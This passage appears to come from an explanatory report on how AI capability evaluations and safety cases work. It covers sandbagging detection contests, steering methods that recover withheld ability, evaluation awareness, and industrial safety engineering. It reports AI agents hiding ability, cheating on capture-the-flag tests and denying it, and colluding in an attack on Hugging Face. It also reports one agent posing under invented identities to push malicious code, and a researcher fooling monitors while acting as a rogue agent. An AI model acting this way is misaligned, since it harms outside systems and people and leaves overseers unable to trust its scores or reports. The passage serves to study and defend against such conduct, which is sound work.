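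In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 examples of the test done correctly. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

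Much of the trouble came from the honest models, whose habits looked suspicious in transcripts. The team also used probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly classified one sandbagger on many tests, but they also raised false alarms about honest models.

Undoing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. After training on a single correct demonstration from the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity does not undermine an inability argument, which depends on how well the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for now.

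The training has to use the right task, though. Training the models on tests where they were not sandbagging did not restore the missing performance, and neither did training them to stop refusing. Redwood described this risk for developers who train a model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. Testers also need at least one correct answer to demonstrate, which may be a problem for tasks they can't do themselves.

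These encouraging results may not generalize. The red team directly trained its models to sandbag, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. But a model that reasoned in writing about its plan might be easier to catch. The tests all had clear right answers, both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and only one blue team took part, so the contest is better evidence that detection can fail than of how often it would.

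Researchers have since found a way to recover withheld ability without any retraining. A language model's internal state at a given point is a long list of numbers, $h$. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared these states when a model was answering honestly and when it was sandbagging. The average difference gives a direction, $v$. They then changed the sandbagging model's state so that its position along $v$ matched the honest value, $t^*$:

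$$h \mapsto h - (h\cdot v)v + t^{*}v.$$

The subtraction removes the current position along $v$, and the last term replaces it with the honest one. Across eleven password-locked models, this edit recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. (A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.) Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found with school science questions also recovered withheld answers about hazardous subjects, so a tester might not need to write dangerous demonstrations.

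The method has limits. A direction found for a model that had been told to answer wrongly did not work on one that had been trained to do so, so a tester would have to know or guess how the sandbagging came about. The method also failed on models altered by "circuit-breaking", which disrupts their internal processing again at every step. It needs a few examples of honest performance to take $t^*$ from, and testers could not get these from a model that never performs honestly in front of them. The largest of the eleven models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading companies.

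In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues reported another internal sign of sandbagging. They studied attention heads, the components through which a language model relates one part of a text to another. When they prompted four open-weight models to give wrong answers, heads that normally varied together did so less. The pattern appeared with all four methods they used to group the heads. When they switched off the heads that had changed most, the models recovered some of the lost performance, though the amount varied by model. Switching off these heads lowered the models' accuracy when answering honestly by at most 1.25 percentage points. Here too, the researchers could compare each model with a version of itself that they knew to be honest.

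### Models that recognise a test

A model might also perform differently only when it detects signs of a test. Le and colleagues trained a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy was 85% without such a hint and 4% with one, and their method recovered about 99% of the difference. It is harder to establish whether the leading companies' models do anything similar without being deliberately trained to, but they often recognise tests.

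Anthropic's checks on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, include an automated audit of its behaviour in staged situations. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, using both the model's words and evidence from its internals. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the published figures. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

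Readers can infer little from these percentages about the size of any error. Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema complained. Reading what a model writes won't settle the matter either, since Anthropic had reported in June that the earlier Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness.

In one small experiment, telling a model that its task came from a benchmark made it cheat less often. The model was Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor peralice gave it a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that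 the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes the work as tentative. It took only a couple of days, and this comparison used one line and one task.

When a model cheats less after being told about a test, its tendencies have changed, which makes tests of its conduct harder to trust but doesn't show that it would also hide a skill. No published figure shows how much Mythos 5.2's scores on tests of dangerous abilities fall when it recognises a test, so a developer has no basis for setting a numerical margin. Fine-tuning the model on the task is more practical than trying to make every test look real, at least if results from models deliberately built to underperform carry over to other models.

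### Scores that are too high

A model can also raise its score by recognising a test. BrowseComp measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its correct answers in those cases were not evidence that it could find obscure information.

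Rule-breaking is common in capture-the-flag tests of hacking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as going beyond the task's stated scope or doing something the rules forbid. Some agents searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked a system that wasn't the target or probed the testing software for leaked answers. All the models tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so AISI suspects that differences in training matter more than capability.

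When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore relies on reviewing transcripts. As far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected its published results, though its automated monitor can miss cases. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

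Correcting for cheating involves some guesswork. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and finds the flag in 30 of them, eight times by cheating. Counting every flag gives a success rate of 30%, and treating the eight as failures gives 22%. The agent might have solved some of the eight properly if it hadn't found a shortcut, so the rate without cheating could be anywhere from 22% to 30%.

For an inability argument, an inflated score is the safer mistake, because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Marking every cheating run as a failure can make the model look less dangerous than it is. An agent that breaks into the testing software has broken a rule, but it has also shown a skill close to the one the testers wanted to measure. They need to record both what the agent managed to do and whether it followed the rules.

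One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### When a test causes harm

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of several models' hacking ability caused damage. The models had fewer safeguards than the company's released products. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's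 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. None of this improved their scores. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and has since tightened limits on internet access and increased its monitoring.

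Other testers have had smaller incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions, discovered in the same month, across 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left them online.

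AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. An attacker would have the internet too, so a test without it might underestimate the danger. AISI is now building finer controls that should let agents download the tools they need without reaching real people. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks to confirm that every task has a legitimate solution.

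## When does a test result support a claim that a model is safe?

After testers have drawn the best performance they can from a model, its developer still has to explain why the score supports a claim about harm. When the score is low, developers usually make the inability argument: a model that could do the dangerous thing would have passed the test, and this one failed, so it can't do the dangerous thing. The argument is valid, but it depends on premises that the score alone can't establish.

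### What the inability argument assumes

The crossword editor wanted to conclude, from 100 failures on unpublished puzzles, that no reader could win the prize by using the model. For that to follow, all of these have to be true:

1. The test puzzles are no harder than the ones the newspaper will print.
2. The testers got at least as much out of the model as any reader could, or as the model would produce if it stopped holding back.
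3. The model, the tools people can connect to it and the readers' skill will stay much as they were during the test.
4. Completing the puzzle is the only way the model could help a reader win.

A proxy task that is harder than the real task weakens an inability argument, because a model could fail the proxy and still succeed at the real task. People often criticise proxies for being too easy, but that matters little in an inability argument, because a model that fails an easy version of a task will probably fail the real one too. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, and treated this as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields. If a model could automate weapons research first, its failure at AI research would not show that it was unable to automate weapons research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D"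 section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged Anthropic's assumption that AI research would come first to be probably right, but asked for an explicit argument for it.

They also noticed a route to harm that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic had considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research completely. But progress could still speed up dramatically, with much the same risks, if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis and people only chose the direction.

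The premise about elicitation fails most easily. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and METR got 0.51, though Anthropic says that the two scores aren't directly comparable. Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were bad, so they show how large an error a company can miss, but not how common such errors are.

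For any widely used model, the premise that conditions won't change will also become false sooner or later, as users find better methods.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model writes a working attack program once, without copying it, it can write one. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have used a poor prompt. The failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill when the testers' methods were more likely to bring out the skill in a model that had it.

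Suppose the testers begin by thinking it equally likely that the model has the skill and that it doesn't. Let $d$ be the chance that their elicitation would reveal the skill if it were there. After a failure, the probability that the model has the skill anyway is

$$\frac{0.5(1-d)}{0.5(1-d)+0.5}=\frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test with no false positives would detect that capability with probability $d$. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability anyway is about 9% with excellent elicitation ($d = 0.9$) and 33% with mediocre elicitation ($d = 0.5$). More tests help only if they would miss the capability for different reasons, so ten negative results from the same faulty scaffold are little more informative than one.

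Succeeding on a proxy task proves only that the model can do that task. For example, a model that answers every question about laboratory technique may still be of little use to someone carrying out an experiment.

### When prompting or fine-tuning gives an upper bound

Redwood Research describes what a developer would have to show before treating a test score as the most a model might do of its own accord. If the testers only prompted a helpful-only model, the developer needs to list the ways the model might underperform and give reasons to think that helpful-only training removed most of them. That training can miss sandbagging confined to a few important tasks, so the developer also needs to argue that such sandbagging is unlikely.

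Redwood suggests looking for three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, without odd gaps. Sandbagging on a few tasks may leave noticeable gaps, and ordinary training is more likely to remove the behavior if it affects many tasks.

When Redwood published this analysis, its author doubted that models were capable of targeted sandbagging. That is harder to assume now that models recognise tests so often, although recognising a test is very different from planning to fail it. Trends also help only where people know roughly what score to expect, and nobody knows how good a model should be at tasks such as altering its internal activity to fool a lie detector.

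A developer that can't rule out sandbagging can fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill. The resulting score is an upper bound if any underperformance in the test would also have appeared in training, if the training penalised it, and if the penalty removed it. Each condition can fail:

- A model can often tell its own writing from somebody else's. It might copy human demonstrations faithfully during training, then underperform in the test, when it is continuing its own text. Redwood's remedy is to splice human passages into the model's writing at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which kind comes next.
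- The model may be better than its teachers at something. It might recognise from the style of an anonymous account who is writing it, for example. Demonstrators who can't do this can't show the model how, and graders may not notice when it is holding back.
- Rare sandbagging may hardly affect the training score, so training may leave it in place. This matters if one success would be enough to do harm.

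The experiments in which fine-tuning undid deliberate sandbagging are encouraging, but they can confirm only that training restores performance the researchers have already seen. If a model had an ability that nobody had ever brought out, these experiments couldn't show that fine-tuning had missed it.

### When models pass the tests

An inability argument also needs a test that the model fails. Several important benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer show how much more the models could do.

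METR estimates an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. The model had succeeded at over 80% of the tasks, which left too few failures to determine precisely where its success rate falls to 50%.

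In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured how long people took on only five of those 31. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the new collection as nearly saturated, and METR has since warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In a March note, METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in the human times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

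For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mostly on what METR did with runs in which the model had cheated. R&D World reported the figures:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, so its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research had to rest on other evidence.

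Harder tests are possible but take a lot of expert time. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, before anyone tested a model. In November 2026, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models therefore still fail at some research work, but establishing this took human judges, whose verdicts are slower and easier to dispute than an automatic score.

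### Asking the staff

Anthropic similarly ran out of useful tests when it wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. In another test, the model made a piece of code run up to 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model still fell short on a few tests, including the harder part of one that required writing a compiler.

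Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic followed up with the other five, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that in the end none of the 16 thought the model could become such a replacement within three months. It also called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

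METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the follow-up question, so the correct count was 15 people who thought it unlikely and one unclear reply. The answers also couldn't support much confidence. The lowest option on the form, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so a respondent who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%. The form said the key question was about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

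The reviewers nonetheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. They relied heavily on METR's own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of science. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use to draw on.

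Anthropic's card also reports that staff working under time pressure used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this had caused a significant problem, but a model disposed to hide its abilities could exploit such an arrangement.

### Do companies explain their conclusions?

In a 2025 post, Stein-Perlman criticized companies for poor elicitation, but mainly for publishing scores without explaining why those scores meant that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it still concluded that the model lacked dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic gave thresholds for Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones determined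 its conclusion.

The companies may have had good reasons that they didn't publish, so none of this proves the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman proposed an easy remedy, which is for companies to explain how they interpret each result and what result would change their minds.

Anthropic's more recent reports do some of this. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic states a threshold for most of its dangerous-capability tests and acknowledges where it can't justify one. It says it is unclear what score should count as a pass on a set of questions about unusual biology. The Claude Opus 4.8 card has a section explaining Anthropic's decision about AI research and another with examples of how the model falls short of human researchers.

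A published threshold may still be hard to interpret. In one trial for Opus 4.6, experts with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the result didn't trigger the warning under either threshold. But Anthropic says it isn't sure how the results of such trials translate into real-world harm, so outsiders have little basis for preferring one threshold to the other.

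### Trials with people

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluations should measure how much closer a model brings a particular kind of person to a particular harm, given what that person already has. A human uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who don't, comes closer to measuring this than a quiz does.

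*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chat models, but no scientific instructions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

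Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most notably growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but none of these differences was statistically significant. More people in the AI group reached almost every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

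The result is evidence against very large effects but is inconclusive about moderate ones. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It also shows that written tasks can be a misleading proxy for laboratory work. CSIS describes another study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. But writing a protocol is only part of the work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

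However, the trial's result is a bound on what a determined person could do only if the participants used the models well. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Novices with better prompting skills, or with software built around the models, might have done better. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

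Trials are also slow. This one took eight weeks to run, and by the time it appeared in February 2026, newer models had replaced those it tested. Trials also get harder to run as AI becomes more useful. METR used to measure how much AI sped up software developers by having them do some tasks without it. In a later study, some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The raw data therefore probably understated the speed-up, and METR now calls the method unreliable.

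### Relying on safeguards

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can instead argue that its safeguards will stop people, or the model itself, from using that ability to cause harm. Anthropic had begun to do this for AI research before it released Opus 4.6. To avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability, it had promised a report on sabotage risks and safeguards for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed its AI research threshold. OpenAI gives safeguards a similar role in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), where it says it built them to deliver the models safely and at scale. At the US government's request, the company initially offered the models only to a small group of partners.

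With this approach, a missed ability doesn't necessarily lead to disaster. But the developer has to show that the safeguards work against someone trying to get past them, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without the safeguards. The argument doesn't work for a model that anyone can download and alter.

Tests of safeguards have had mixed results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought that current models would find this much harder because monitors could read their planning. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

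### Bringing in outside assessors

Tests before release also leave out what a model might do inside the company that made it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI agents.

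METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own systems. Agents could finish some software projects that would take experts weeks, but they were weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality.

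METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have kept it running if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months.

An assessment like this depends on more than one test score, because a rogue deployment requires means, motive and opportunity together. The evidence about motive is the weakest of the three, since models often recognise tests of their behaviour, and METR gave such tests little weight. The case for monitoring depends on models continuing to need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, as METR found they did in early 2026.

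METR's report also depends on the companies' cooperation. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact confidential information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

Evaluations of single models have been more tightly restricted. OpenAI had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

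METR had more access when it studied Anthropic again that autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

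## How is a system built for one purpose shown to be safe?

Engineers who build aircraft controls, railway signals or medical devices start arguing for a system's safety before there is anything to test. They state the system's purpose, identify its hazards, decide how much risk to accept and design the system to stay within that limit. They then check that it stays within the limit, write up the argument, and repeat the relevant steps when the system changes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

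### Finding the hazards

The stated purpose has to come with operating conditions, because the same machine poses different dangers in different places. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Engineers call a driverless car's stated operating conditions its operational design domain. The domain might cover motorways but not city streets, and the car has to detect when it has left the domain.

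Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards, which are potential sources of harm. In one common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers take each output of the system and ask what would happen if it were absent, late or wrong. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests that AI may need extra prompts, such as "is biased" or "is a lie". The table applies the method to IDx-DR, the detector of diabetic eye disease. The analysis is only an illustration, but Abràmoff and colleagues describe all the safeguards in the last column.

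| Prompt | What could happen | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong: clears a diseased eye | The patient waits a year for another test and may lose sight | A minimum sensitivity |
| Wrong: flags a healthy eye | The patient has an unnecessary appointment | A minimum specificity, and a specialist's examination before any treatment |
| Absent | The patient goes home without a result | Instant feedback on photo quality, and eye drops to widen the pupils if photos keep failing |
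| Late | The patient leaves before the result arrives | A verdict within seconds |
| Biased | The program misses more disease in some groups than in others | Detectors for signs that don't vary with ethnicity, and accuracy checks by age, sex and race |

Other methods trace causes. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could produce it, while failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from the failure of a single part. None of these methods guarantees a complete list. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that accidents often happen when every part works as intended but the parts interact unexpectedly.

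Engineers then turn the hazards into requirements. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that looks for wildfires from a satellite. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To prevent this, the system must detect 95% of the active fires its instrument captures, locate them to within 200 metres, and alert the services within three hours of a fire starting. The other hazard is a false alarm that sends crews away from real fires, so the system may raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

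### Deciding how much risk to accept

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone has to act. Engineers can estimate a risk, but deciding how much of it people should bear is a political question. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this distinction to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which accuses AI companies of misusing the terms of safety engineering. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people exposed, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. British regulation also expects operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

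Engineers can use a threshold like this to set targets for individual parts. Suppose a chemical reactor would overheat dangerously once every ten years without protection, and its operator may accept only one such accident in 20,000 years. The automatic shutdown system must then fail no more than once in 2,000 emergencies. The international standard IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

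| Level | Chance of failure per emergency, for systems that rarely have to act | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, for systems that act often or all the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

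The reactor's shutdown system would need SIL 3. For software, the level mainly determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it, so a SIL 3 label doesn't mean anyone has measured the failure rate. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing doubts about integrity levels but would still like an equivalent for AI. They see schemes such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as a possible forerunner, though these tie safeguards to what a model can do and don't set a failure rate.

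### Design, verification and validation

The safest response to a hazard is to remove it. If engineers can't remove it, they try to make the harm less likely or less severe. Habli and colleagues describe a program that learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can be dangerous, and the program recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who treated the same patients. Its developers retrained it with a penalty for large changes and with information about how much each dose differed from the last. This cut the rate to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

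Engineers can also put a simpler program, or guard, around an AI component to limit what it can do. On a drone, for instance, a guard can block any command that would cause an unexpectedly sharp turn. Bloomfield and Rushby favour such guards because engineers can check a small conventional program far more thoroughly than a neural network. But a guard that has to recognise pedestrians probably needs to use AI, which makes it hard to check too.

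Verification means checking that the system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that a system that meets those requirements will be safe where people use it. The wildfire detector could meet every requirement and still fail validation if fires in the region spread so fast that a warning after three hours came too late.

For conventional software, engineers verify that the detailed specification satisfies the requirements, that the code satisfies the specification, and that any extra code does no harm. They can't do this line by line for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training, not from a written specification. This is true of both purpose-built and general networks, so their developers depend heavily on tests.

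### The eye-disease trial

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory study. The 2018 trial tested the program in ordinary clinics, where Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes between January and July 2017. The clinics' own staff, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training. IDx, the program's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

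Expert photographers also took wider images of each patient's eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the program's results, and the majority grade counted as the correct answer. The analysis covered the 819 people who had both a result from the program and a complete expert grading.

| Expert grading | Program said refer | Program said screen again in 12 months | Total |
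| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More-than-mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model, which also corrected the specificity to account for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited partway through.

The pass marks of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity applied to the measured results. The formal statistical test was easier, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. It did so, with 95% confidence intervals that began at 81.8% for sensitivity and 88.3% for specificity. But the interval for sensitivity includes values below 85%, so the trial did not prove that the program would detect at least 85% of cases in the wider population.

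Missing results could also have made the program look more accurate than it was. Forty people had no complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated as if the program had been wrong about all 40, which lowered the sensitivity to 80.7% and the specificity to 89.8%. The main analysis also left out the 33 people whose photographs the program had rejected, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would put the sensitivity at about 83%.

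Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the program did worse than in the laboratory because the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the program's, beginners took the program's photographs, and the patients were a less selected group. From the laboratory figure, a developer would have expected the program to miss about six of the 198 patients with the disease, but it missed 25.

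A program that misses one case in eight would not meet even SIL 1, if that standard applied to medical screening. That miss rate is easier to accept here because fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, and those who use the program should have another test within a year. The program also identified 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had detected between 33% and 73% of cases, though nobody compared them with the program on the same patients.

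### The safety case and later changes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other British industries followed after disasters of their own. The regulator sets goals, and the operator must show how it has met them.

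For IDx-DR, the main claim might be that primary care clinics can safely use it to screen adults with diabetes. Supporting claims might be that the program detects enough disease, that clinic staff can take good enough photographs, and that the patients it refers see a specialist. The trial provides evidence for the first two but not for the third, which depends on the clinics and the patients. Writing out a safety case reveals gaps like this.

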